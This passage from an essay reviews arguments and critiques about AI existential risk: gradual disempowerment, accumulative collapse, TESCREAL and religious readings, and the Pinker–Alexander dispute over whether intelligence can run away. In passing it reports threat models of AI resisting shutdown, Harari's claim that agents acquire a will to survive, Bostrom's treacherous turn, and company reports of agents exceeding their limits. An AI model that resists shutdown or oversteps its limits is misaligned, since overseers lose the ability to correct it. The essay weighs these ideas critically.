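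Harari says that the last four years have shown that AI agents "can acquire the will to survive", which goes well beyond the thin sense. He gave no example in the talk, and his supporting argument was about living things: evolution teaches anything that wants to survive to lie. Bostrom's account requires fewer assumptions, since a machine could resist being switched off merely because that would interrupt its task. Harari also compared AI to the Anglo-Saxon mercenaries who, according to legend, were hired by the British king Vortigern to fight his enemies and then took the country for themselves. Those mercenaries had ambitions of their own, so the story is much closer to Bostrom's treacherous turn than to the slow delegation in *Homo Deus*. Someone who doubts that machines will have ambitions can reject the comparison and still accept the argument in *Homo Deus*.

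### Gradual disempowerment

The fullest version of that older argument comes from AI researchers. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without a sudden jump in AI abilities or a plot by the machines. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests as well as they do partly because people act deliberately, such as by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They think people overlook the other reason, which is that these systems can't run without human work and thought.

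About 60 per cent of American national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. People can buy coffee because they have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. If AI does the work, the money goes elsewhere and growers lose their reason to grow coffee. In culture, beliefs that destroyed the communities holding them tended to die out with them. An ideology that AIs could keep alive and spread would not have that limit.

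States depend on people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and work as officials, and people can refuse. Kulveit and colleagues point to countries funded by oil revenue, whose governments need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them. A state that was funded by taxes on AI companies and policed its citizens with machines would be in a similar position. This argument generalizes Harari's point about Hitler's hospitals and adds some present-day evidence.

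Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable but control a shrinking part of the economy. If human income doubled while total output grew twentyfold, people who once received all of the output would receive a tenth of it, though most of them would feel richer. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs because AI operations outbid them for land and energy. They think this could end in extinction.

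The state could tax the machines and share out the proceeds, as Harari expects Sweden to do, but Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would then depend for their income on a government that no longer depended on them for revenue. Competition makes the problem worse, since a firm or country that insists on human decisions may lose to one that doesn't. All this could happen even if every AI did exactly what its user asked, so solving the problem that worries Yudkowsky and Soares would not prevent it.

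One gap in the argument is ownership. AI systems don't own the wealth they produce, and if shareholders keep it, a small number of rich people would rule. That would be terrible for everyone else, but humanity as a whole would not have lost control. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI work would be too fast and complex for owners to oversee, and that some systems might effectively own themselves. Self-ownership is much more likely in a country that recognizes AI systems as legal persons, the possibility Harari asks about.

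### Slow decline and sudden collapse

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts "decisive" risks, in which a superintelligence causes one abrupt disaster, with "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a sudden collapse from which it can't recover.

Her scenario is set in 2040. Fake videos and propaganda have ruined public debate, household devices are open to hackers, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments that nobody trusts can't restore order or cooperate with each other. Regional conflicts grow into wars. None of the earlier harms would have ended civilisation alone, but together they left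 it unable to withstand a shock.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites how quickly Covid-19 disrupted trade and daily life everywhere. The example only partly supports her, because supply chains and economies largely recovered within a few years. Connections also let countries share help, vaccines and spare parts. She makes a good case that AI could leave societies fragile, but a weaker one that the damage would be permanent, as an existential catastrophe would have to be.

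*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) groups two different dangers under "gradual or accumulative" loss of control. Kasirzadeh describes a society that breaks down, while Kulveit and colleagues describe one that may work better, with less crime and faster growth, even as people lose their say in it. Kasirzadeh wants a network of regulators to watch for fragility, much as financial regulators watch banks. Those regulators could miss a loss of human influence in a prosperous society, so Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring that influence directly, for example by tracking the share of major company decisions that AI systems make.

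### Whether people would put up with it

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both accounts leave out most of the conflict over technology. He thinks they extend present trends as if technology drove history and people only watched. The feedback loops they describe all make matters worse, whereas people in real societies also resist. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. He expects AI to produce similar conflicts, perhaps between "AI-loyalists" whose income depends on the industry and radicals who have lost theirs. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to take different paths, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

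Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectation of superintelligence changes society enough to redirect the technology. A prediction of runaway AI could then prove false because it frightened people into stopping the technology. He doesn't claim that they would succeed, and a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. He also accepts that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any upheaval, or that an AI takeover might happen regardless.

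Jedlička's criticism is right about the tone of the gradual scenarios but somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, and who discuss protest and revolution. They answer that machines could replace the workers who strike and the soldiers who refuse to shoot. Jedlička's historical cases don't refute this, because the machine-breakers lost. His more recent example, the 2023 Writers Guild of America strike, is more encouraging. The writers demanded rules on the use of AI and had some bargaining power because the studios still needed them. Such resistance has the best chance early, while employers and governments still depend on people, but at that stage the losses are small and easy to ignore.

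## Critics who read the discourse as religion and ideology

Jedlička asks what people would do if the gradual scenarios began to come true. Other critics ask why anyone finds stories about superintelligence convincing. Some answer that the stories repeat old religious beliefs about the end of the world. Others trace the stories to a group of related movements that have money and influence in the AI industry and, according to these critics, descend from eugenics.

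### The parallel with the apocalypse

The scholar of religion Robert Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, compared popular science books about robots and AI with early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. He found that in both, people feel alienated in the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect purified bodies fit to live in it. He argues that the AI writers give these hopes the authority of science. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, called the belief in transcendently intelligent computers and uploaded minds ubiquitous in public discussion of robotics and AI.

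In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) extends the comparison to people who fear AI. Thelot says that prophecies of a violent end tend to have six stages: a spoiled present, a prophecy, a tribulation that usually only the worthy survive, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue by some higher power, and utopia. In the AI version, people lose their jobs during the tribulation, a misaligned superintelligence threatens everyone, and the researcher who solves the alignment problem rescues humanity.

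Moravec's and Kurzweil's complaints about the present only loosely match those of ancient apocalyptic writers. Many of the ancient writers lived under foreign rule and believed that evil powers ran the world. Moravec and Kurzweil complain about short lives and slow brains, and in Kurzweil's account of history each decade achieves more than the last. Yudkowsky and Soares have even less in common with a prophet who wants the old world swept away, because they are trying to save the existing world.

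The idea of an imminent break matches religious prophecy more closely. Vinge's Singularity, like the Day of Judgement, would come soon, and nobody can see past it. But a prophet announces what God has decided, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares say what will happen if somebody builds a superintelligence, and they campaign to prevent it. Thelot writes that both kinds of story anticipate a cataclysm "not only inevitable but necessary for the arrival of paradise", but hardly anyone in the AI debate believes this. The pessimists think people can still avoid the cataclysm and that no paradise would follow it, and the optimists mostly expect paradise without a cataclysm. Thelot's six stages combine the optimists' promise with the pessimists' warning.

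The closest parallel between religion and transhumanism is the promise of a new body. Moravec's patient leaves a dying body and wakes in a better one. But a believer trusts God to raise the same person who died, while Kurzweil worries that the person in the new body would be somebody else. The parallel also applies only to the transhumanists. Bostrom's argument about paperclips and Harari's about the useless class do not depend on mind uploading.

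Geraci's three elements do not include a saved remnant, the few whom God spares. Thelot adds one, saying that only people with access to the right tools will join the "Techno-Rapture". This is a serious worry about inequality, which Harari also raises when he describes a biological caste, but these people would be saved by their wealth rather than their faith. The extinction argument has no remnant, because if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the people who gave the warning die with everybody else.

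Critics also assign the roles in the religious parallel differently. The philosopher Émile Torres casts AGI as the God that atheists decided to build for themselves, while Thelot often casts superintelligence as the Antichrist. A comparison this flexible will fit many stories, including true ones. Thelot's example of a non-religious rescue is a team of scientists who work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. An astronomer who had found a real asteroid on course for Earth would tell a story with several of the same stages, so finding those stages in a warning doesn't show that it is false.

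Thelot nevertheless concludes that the AI warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties", and cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for apocalyptic events. The list is a good reason to distrust people who announce dates, but it could not include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

Geraci argues for a shared ancestry, which could explain the resemblance. In an extract from a later book, published by ThePrint as *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement*, he traces technology's promise of salvation to Christian theology. The theologian William Grassie, quoted by CTNS, a centre for theology and science, calls the Singularity movement "a kind of secular religion". They may well be right about the source of the hope, but Moravec got his dates from nerve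 fibres and the price of computing, which readers can check without knowing any theology.

In a passage that Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) quote, the anthropologist Beth Singler writes that advances in AI mix with people's dreams of the future and affect how they think of themselves now, depending on the stories that experts and laypeople tell. Her claim depends less on whether the predictions are true, since stories about the end of the world can change how people live whether or not the end comes. In *Will AI Create A Religion?*, Singler (2024) examines how popular discussion depicts religious life shaped by algorithms.

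### TESCREAL, letter by letter

The best-known ideological critique comes from Torres, a former longtermist, and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. Their 2024 paper on "the TESCREAL bundle" argues that a cluster of movements explains why companies are trying to build AGI at all. Torres explains the acronym in an earlier essay, Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. It covers seven ideologies, roughly in order of appearance:

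- **T**ranshumanism, the backbone of the bundle, aims to re-engineer the human species into posthumans.
- **E**xtropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement, the one Max More led. It has mostly merged into its successors.
- **S**ingularitarianism adds the belief that the Singularity will help to bring about utopia.
- **C**osmism extends the programme to the universe. Ben Goertzel, whom Torres credits with naming AGI, expects future technology to deliver "by scientific means, most of the promises of religions".
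- **R**ationalism grew out of LessWrong, a website that Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and tries to improve how people reason.
- **E**ffective **a**ltruism uses evidence and calculation to find out how to do the most good.
- **L**ongtermism gives great moral weight to the far future. Torres cites Bostrom's estimate that the future could contain at least 10^58 digital people, beside whom the 1.3 billion now in severe poverty hardly register.

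Torres grants that companies also want profit, but thinks profit explains only part of the race to build AGI. These movements share a vision of abundance, immortality and trillions of posthumans living among the stars, and AGI looks like the quickest way to achieve it. Some members therefore want to build AGI fast, while others fear that a badly made AGI would destroy humanity and prevent the utopia. Torres considers the two groups branches of one movement, and considers it dangerous because a utopia that large could seem to justify almost any sacrifice by people now alive.

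The paper's most serious charge is that the values behind much of the drive for AGI are "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century", as DAIR, Gebru's research institute, puts it on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Gebru and Torres argue that, as a result, racism, sexism, class prejudice and contempt for disabled people remain widespread in the movement, and that its systems harm marginalised groups.

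Some of the evidence for a link to eugenics is strong. Julian Huxley, who proposed the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Torres calls transhumanism "liberal eugenics", a term that usually means improvement chosen by parents and individuals rather than imposed by the state. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks included the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children until humanity became "less brainy but more fertile", though he added that IQ scores had been rising. Torres also cites an old email in which Bostrom made a racist claim about intelligence. Bostrom apologised for using a racial slur in it but, according to Torres, did not take back the claim. Torres also cites a former effective altruist who reported that the movement's leaders tested a scoring system that took points off members with an IQ below 120.

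The connection with eugenics shows a preoccupation with ranking minds, and it is fair to ask people who plan a superior species what they think of existing humans. But it does much less to explain the prediction that machines will surpass us. Huxley's essay did not mention thinking machines, and Turing and Good reached the idea by thinking about what computers could do. The connection bears mainly on the moral claim that more intelligent beings would be an improvement. It is most damaging to Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which includes a preference for a posthuman future.

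Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* accepts that the acronym describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that anyone who delays it is responsible for deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are nothing special, that AI will shape the future more than almost any other technology, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech.

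Brennan objects that Torres treats the assumptions behind a conversation as the beliefs of everyone who takes part. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Torres's essay sets a very low bar by defining a "TESCREAList" as anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies". Globaia's guide to the 2024 paper notes that not everyone associated with the ideologies holds all the views, and that the paper is about what drives the race to AGI. That limit is sensible, but it means we can infer little from the label about what any particular person thinks.

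### How Bostrom and Floridi tell the story

Ideology can also show in the way an author tells a story. *Unknown Future, Repeated Present* (Simeone, 2022) compares Bostrom with the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who considers talk of an intelligence explosion irresponsibly distracting. Bostrom thinks a possible disaster deserves study even if it is improbable, and that refusing to give probabilities only hides the uncertainty. Floridi calls superintelligence "a mere logical possibility" and wants people to focus on what is plausible. He points out that growth curves often flatten.

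Bostrom and Floridi also notice different kinds of harm. Simeone borrows the environmental writer Rob Nixon's term "slow violence", which means damage that builds up gradually and out of sight. A search engine that completes people's queries with stereotypes makes a less gripping story than a machine that takes over the world in an afternoon, and the search engine's victims usually remain anonymous. Simeone reads Floridi's complaint that futurists write as if war, famine and injustice were negligible as a demand for attention to slow violence. Bostrom gives priority to avoiding harm from AI, while Floridi wants to use AI to do good. Simeone finds the same division in the Renaissance, when some thinkers hoped that machines would repair part of the damage of the Fall and others thought that fallible human reason tainted every machine.

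The contrast has limits, some of which Simeone points out. Bostrom spends many pages on slow routes to superintelligence, and both he and Floridi dislike science fiction's influence on the subject. Bostrom complains about "inane Terminator pictures", and Floridi about "the curse of the airport bestseller".

Simeone explains well why some dangers get more attention than others, but readers can't use this analysis to judge which danger is greater. In one of Simeone's own comparisons, early geologists who believed in gradual change dismissed theories of sudden catastrophe as sensational. Geologists now accept that slow processes formed most of the landscape, but also that an asteroid helped to kill the dinosaurs, an explanation that anyone judging the theories by their style would have rejected.

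Grba is much harsher than Simeone. He describes a "techno-utopian complex" of transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism, which holds that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of wellbeing. He also blames science fiction more than Torres does. Novels have inspired several generations of engineers, and some colleges use them to teach AI, but novelists write for dramatic effect, so their stories are poor forecasts.

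Grba's criticism of Bostrom is less careful. He says Bostrom never explains how superintelligence would emerge, but this overlooks the routes Simeone mentions. He also sees no reason why software would make domination its ultimate purpose. Bostrom doesn't claim that it would; he describes a machine that seeks power as a means to whatever purpose it already has.

### What 81 academic papers leave out

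Torres, Grba and Simeone concentrate on a few prominent authors. Bareis and colleagues examined the peer-reviewed literature more systematically. On 27 September 2024 they searched two large databases, Scopus and Web of Science, for work that combined AI with terms such as "existential risk" and "human extinction", or that mentioned uncontrollable or rogue AI. They found 233 entries, or 188 without duplicates. From the abstracts they chose 110 papers, all in English and mainly about existential risk and AI, and they dropped another 29 after closer reading. At least two of the three researchers read each of the 81 that remained, with these questions:

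1. How do the papers define AI, connect it with existential risk and understand risk?
2. How do they treat timing, probability and plausibility?
3. Which material, institutional, economic and social conditions do they discuss?

Many papers define AI by comparing it with people, using the Turing test, games or benchmarks. A considerable proportion bring in consciousness, sentience or autonomy, often on the assumption that these will simply appear as algorithms improve. This criticism applies less to Bostrom than to those papers, because his argument doesn't require a machine that feels anything. The papers then move from AI to AGI, which they define so poorly that Bareis and colleagues call it a mindset rather than a theory. A few writers doubt that a definition helps and begin instead with what needs protection, such as the right to life, which a self-driving car can already threaten.

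Probability figures are very common. Dung argues that AI will have permanently disempowered humanity by 2100 at the latest. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that systems built on language models could cut the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AGI to about 0.05 per cent, and Turchin proposes 5 per cent as a minimum standard for acceptable risk. Bareis and colleagues think such numbers make guesses seem objective and make authors look like experts who can calculate the future. Their suggestion is plausible, though they didn't test how readers react, and it applies equally to reassuring and frightening figures.

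On the third question, almost none of the papers discuss what AI development depends on, such as investment, chips, data centres and politics. Nearly all describe AI as an autonomous agent whose abilities keep growing. Among the exceptions, Thorstad points to physical limits on computing, and Leggett compares uncontrolled AI to an economy of corporations that pursue a return on capital above everything else.

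Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries", problems that would be nice to have compared with present ones, than to plausible paths that policymakers should prioritize. The review does not support so strong a conclusion. An argument that ignores the supply of chips is incomplete, but this doesn't show that a shortage would stop a dangerous system. The review also describes its results with words such as "many" and "almost no" instead of counts, so readers can't tell how common each fault is.

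The review's sample leaves out the books by Bostrom and by Yudkowsky and Soares, along with the online essays that contain much of the debate. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that the two databases don't cover every scientific view, and that critics seem to publish elsewhere. The search ended in September 2024, too early to include *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper that deals at length with the economy and the state, or the 2025 and 2026 company reports of agents going beyond their limits. The review is therefore good evidence that a body of academic writing had neglected economics and politics by that date, but weak evidence about the best arguments available now.

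Grouping different views of AI together can mislead. Bareis and colleagues write that Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped to bring the existential-risk agenda into US policymaking, but Andreessen thinks the risk is very low and wants AI built faster.

### Whether the origin of a claim matters

Rejecting the fear of superintelligence because of its origins would be the genetic fallacy, judging a claim by its source instead of by the evidence, even if the critics are right that the fear began with lapsed Christians and admirers of Julian Huxley. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, report this reply from researchers who hold that work to prevent an AI catastrophe is worthwhile "independent of the merits or demerits of other views" its originators hold. Georges Lemaître, who proposed an early version of the Big Bang theory, was a Catholic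 priest, and some physicists distrusted the theory because it sounded like Genesis. Measurements of radiation left over from the early universe persuaded most of them.

Origins matter more when evidence of that kind is missing and readers have to trust someone's judgement. Yudkowsky's near-certainty depends on a judgement about how often unforeseen changes would be deadly. If he and the people who check his reasoning have read the same books and share the same hopes, they are more likely to miss the same mistakes. Bristow and colleagues describe the complaint that researchers on AI extinction risk are mostly highly educated, affluent, secular white men. That is a reason to give their agreement less weight, but it doesn't refute any step of the argument.

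People outside the movements share the worry. Turing expected machines to take control in 1951, before Huxley published his essay on transhumanism. Bareis and colleagues themselves name Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most distinguished AI researchers, among the scientists who make the strongest claims about AI's dangers. Steve Bannon and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, who are not Extropians, signed the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. Many of these later converts presumably got the argument from Bostrom or Yudkowsky, so their support is not independent confirmation, but it does show that people can find the argument persuasive without wanting to upload their minds and live for ever.

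Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, because anyone who expects AI to cause extinction within 30 years will worry about AI, whatever their philosophy. Bristow and colleagues agree that the likelihood of uncontrollable AI is one of the root differences, but they also find a difference in values. Some researchers want to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while others put those who already bear the heaviest burdens first. These priorities affect how they would allocate limited money and attention even if they agreed on the odds. But they can still agree on some policies. Brennan points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which is close to what Yudkowsky wants.

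## Is intelligence one quantity, and could its growth run away?

Whether superintelligence is a coherent prospect depends on two of the factual questions that divide people over AI. The first is whether a machine can be more intelligent than humans in general, or only better at particular jobs. The second is whether AI systems that improve AI systems would set off accelerating growth or run into harder and harder problems.

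### Pinker: many mechanisms, each with its limits

In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined because he thinks competitive debates are a poor way to seek the truth, and instead set out his arguments in an open letter in Quillette on 26 September. Alexander replied at length on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. On 23 November Pinker (2026) published a long essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, on consciousness, altruism and rationality as well as intelligence.

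In the letter Alexander quotes, Pinker complains that pessimists treat intelligence as an amount of power that rises from animals to dull humans, clever humans, AI and finally omniscience. He thinks that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it cannot know more about the world than observation and experiment have revealed.

Pinker had made the case more fully in an essay that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published, with a reply, as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022). He defines intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". By this definition, a basketball tactic can be clever if the team is trying to win but stupid if it is trying to lose, and may work under professional rules but fail under college rules. Pinker concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are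 goals and environments, and that engineers will build "better and better gadgets" but no superintelligence.

He knows that people who do well on one part of an IQ test tend to do well on the others, and that psychologists call the common factor g. He compares g to horsepower, which is a meaningful number but doesn't explain how a car moves.

Aaronson admits that he has no principled definition of superintelligence. He offers the example of a machine that would say whatever Albert Einstein would say, but think a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. If brains work by computation, such a machine is possible in principle, and most people would call it superintelligent.

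Pinker replied that Einstein was not exceptional in many fields. In the early 1950s Einstein thought only a world government could save mankind, and a machine that gave the same advice in seconds would be no wiser. Pinker also argued that there are so many possible scientific theories that searching them a thousand times faster would hardly help, and that experiments would still take just as long.

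Aaronson answered the point about search by noting that the simulated Einstein would have the real one's talent for looking in the right places even before anyone sped him up. That seems right. The point about experiments is harder to answer. If a project is half thinking and half waiting for results, thinking a thousand times faster only halves the total time. A better thinker might need fewer experiments, but waiting for results would still limit progress, much more in medicine, where a drug trial can take years, than in mathematics.

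### Alexander: abilities that rise together

Alexander argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any sense that most people care about, and that the process that produced the improvement will also produce GPT-7, 8 and 9. Pinker had doubted in 2022 that larger models would stop making GPT-3's blunders. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but he knows of no good argument that it will do so just below human ability.

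He argues that abilities are correlated in animals as well as people. In tests of rats, primates and birds, the animals that do well on one test tend to do well on others. In AI, the systems that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in either.

His main statistical evidence comes from Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They collected the scores of 77 language models from 21 families on eight standard tests covering general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and several languages. They used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sums of scores that best capture the differences between models. The first sum was roughly an average of all eight scores and accounted for nearly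 80 per cent of the variation. Adding a second, weighted towards reasoning, and a third, weighted towards programming, brought the total to about 97 per cent.

Alexander writes that one factor explains about 80 per cent of the variance in an AI's scores on "any benchmark". That figure is for the eight tests taken together, and the share for a single test could be much higher or lower. None of the eight involved sonnets or political forecasts.

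He also cites the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from dozens of benchmarks (41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*). The formula, set out in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, comes from educational testing, where it allows examiners to compare students who sat different exams:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. When C equals D, the expected score is 50 per cent. In Epoch's example, ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4. A model with an ECI of 140 should score about 25 per cent on it, and a model with an ECI of 150 about 72 per cent.

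Epoch AI gives each model a single number for ability, so its method assumes that ability has one dimension and can't show that it does. The evidence is how well that number matches the model's separate benchmark scores, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a very good match. It also compares benchmarks in pairs and finds a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that both tests ranked the models identically. Tests of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding, agreed nearly as well as tests of the same kind (0.68 against 0.79).

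### What a common factor shows

Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Suppose a school measured the height, vocabulary, running speed and arithmetic of every child from five to fifteen. All four rise with age, so one factor would explain most of the differences, even though learning words doesn't make children taller. Similarly, a 2025 model beats a 2019 model on almost any test. Epoch warns that a wide spread of release dates raises the correlations, and that models released close together might rank quite differently from one test to another.

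A common factor shows that abilities have risen together, which is useful for prediction. Ruan and colleagues could predict GPT-4's performance as an agent (a system that carries out tasks in many steps) from the scores of much weaker models on simpler tests. But a common factor doesn't show why the abilities rose together. Epoch's analyst describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do at unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and the scores rise together because customers want models that do everything and developers pay for all of that work.

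Benchmark scores look much the same in either world. On the newer and more varied set of tests behind the ECI, the first component captures only about half of the variance. A weak second component is highest for models that are good at multi-step tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI system. The analyst takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models had not also become exceptional at mathematics.

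He suggests testing the question with a benchmark for an unusual skill that no developer has trained for. If scores on it still followed the general factor, that would favour the deep world. But outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't easily tell which skills are unusual.

Alexander's case doesn't depend on the deep world, however, as his last piece of evidence shows. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), a joke paper dated 1 April 2017 whose nine authors included Tegmark, claims to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a human. One of its seven arguments is that "human-level largeness" has no meaning, because it might refer to height, weight, volume or "the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height". It argues that any machine will be larger than people by some measures and smaller by others,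 so the prediction that machines will outgrow humans is "not even wrong". Alexander replies that a cruise ship is bigger than a person. It may be unclear whether a short, fat man is bigger than a tall, thin one, but "bigger" still has a clear meaning in extreme cases.

The parody refutes the claim that general superiority makes no sense. A machine made of a thousand unrelated mechanisms, like Pinker's gadgets, could meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence if each mechanism were good enough. But the parody doesn't show that anyone will build such a machine. Today's AI systems are still partly like the lamp posts that Garfinkel and colleagues mention, which exceed human size in one narrow dimension. Alexander thinks that steady improvement will eventually carry AI systems past people even in the systems' weakest skills. That depends on improvement continuing in every skill, which is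 much less certain if each skill has to be developed and paid for separately.

### Bostrom's formula

Whether improvement would continue, and how fast, is the subject of a formula in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving an AI system. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, which is high when a lot of effort achieves little. At first people supply all the effort. As the system gets better at AI research, it supplies more of the effort, so optimisation power grows with intelligence.

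A simple model of that later stage is dI/dt = c·I^k, where I is intelligence, t is time, and c sets the initial speed. If the effort is proportional to I and recalcitrance stays constant, then k = 1, which is also the starting assumption of Kurzweil's law. If recalcitrance rises with the square root of I, because each improvement is harder than the last, then k = 0.5. If recalcitrance falls with the square root of I, then k = 1.5. Suppose that I starts at 1 and c is 0.5 a year:

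| Years | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

In the last column I = 1/(1 − t/4)², which grows without limit as t approaches four years. No real machine becomes infinitely intelligent, so something missing from the equation, such as the supply of electricity, must stop the growth before then. The three columns hardly differ at one year, so early observations don't reliably show which curve AI is following. Even the slowest curve reaches 16 after twelve years without an explosion, so it is not very reassuring either.

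The model also requires a scale on which "twice as intelligent" has a clear meaning. The essay *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* argues that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence is a quantity. It criticises the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for comparing successive GPT models to a preschooler, a schoolchild and a clever teenager, as if the stages of childhood were equal steps on a single scale.

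This objection weakens the case for runaway growth more than it weakened the idea of superintelligence. The zero point and units of the ECI are arbitrary. Epoch AI's *FAQ* adds that, when the index was launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person takes) that an AI completes half the time. Steady growth on the ECI is therefore exponential growth in the time horizon. The same machines have a k of 0 on the first scale and 1 on the second, so a claim about runaway growth has to specify what is growing.

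### Thorstad: harder ideas and physical limits

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom gives enough support for growth on that scale. His first reason, according to *Summary*, a précis of the paper on an effective altruism forum, is that sustained exponential or faster growth is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence.

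His next reason is that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers pick the easy ones first. The usual example is Moore's law. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s, which is a rise in what Bostrom calls recalcitrance.

How much this slows a feedback loop depends on how fast research effort can grow. The number of transistors doubled about 20 times over the same period, so each doubling needed only about 15 per cent more effort than the one before. If each doubling of an AI's ability also doubled the research effort it could supply, effort would grow much faster than difficulty. The growing difficulty of finding ideas therefore doesn't rule out an explosion by itself, though AI research may get harder much faster than chip design did, and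 "doubling an AI's ability" raises the problem of units again.

The results of Ruan and colleagues give Thorstad some support. Within each family of models, their general factor rises with the logarithm of the computing power used in training, so each equal gain in the score requires multiplying that computing power by the same factor, perhaps ten. The evidence Alexander uses to show that abilities rise together is therefore also evidence that each gain takes more computing power than the last. Sam Altman, whom *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* quotes, accepts this logarithmic relationship but claims that the value of extra intelligence rises faster than exponentially. If he is right, small gains in intelligence could still change a great deal.

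Thorstad also points to physical limits. Components can't shrink below the size of atoms, and circuits have to get rid of their heat. These limits guarantee that growth stops somewhere, so the infinity in the table can't be literal. But they give little reason to think growth stops near human ability, since the brain runs on only about 20 watts.

The need to run experiments may limit AI progress sooner. AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips, so a million artificial researchers would be of little use if they had to share the same computers. This is Pinker's point about the pace of discovery, applied to AI itself. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used data from four leading AI companies to estimate how far research labour can replace computing power. Labour could replace it fairly well in one version of the model, but not in another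 that accounted for the growing size of the largest experiments. Data from so few companies can't establish which version is right.

### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion from the history of technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish between inventing methods, building products and adopting those products, and expect adoption to be slow because people, organisations and laws adapt slowly. Factories took around forty years to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Hospitals and courts have good reason to be at least as cautious with AI.

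The slow adoption of new technology is a strong argument against a sudden transformation of the whole economy. It is a weaker argument against an intelligence explosion, which could begin inside a few AI companies that write their own software, need no regulator's permission to use it, and can adopt a new model on the day it finishes training. Slow adoption elsewhere would still matter indirectly, because a company whose products sold slowly would have trouble paying for chips and larger experiments.

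### How much AI research AI already does

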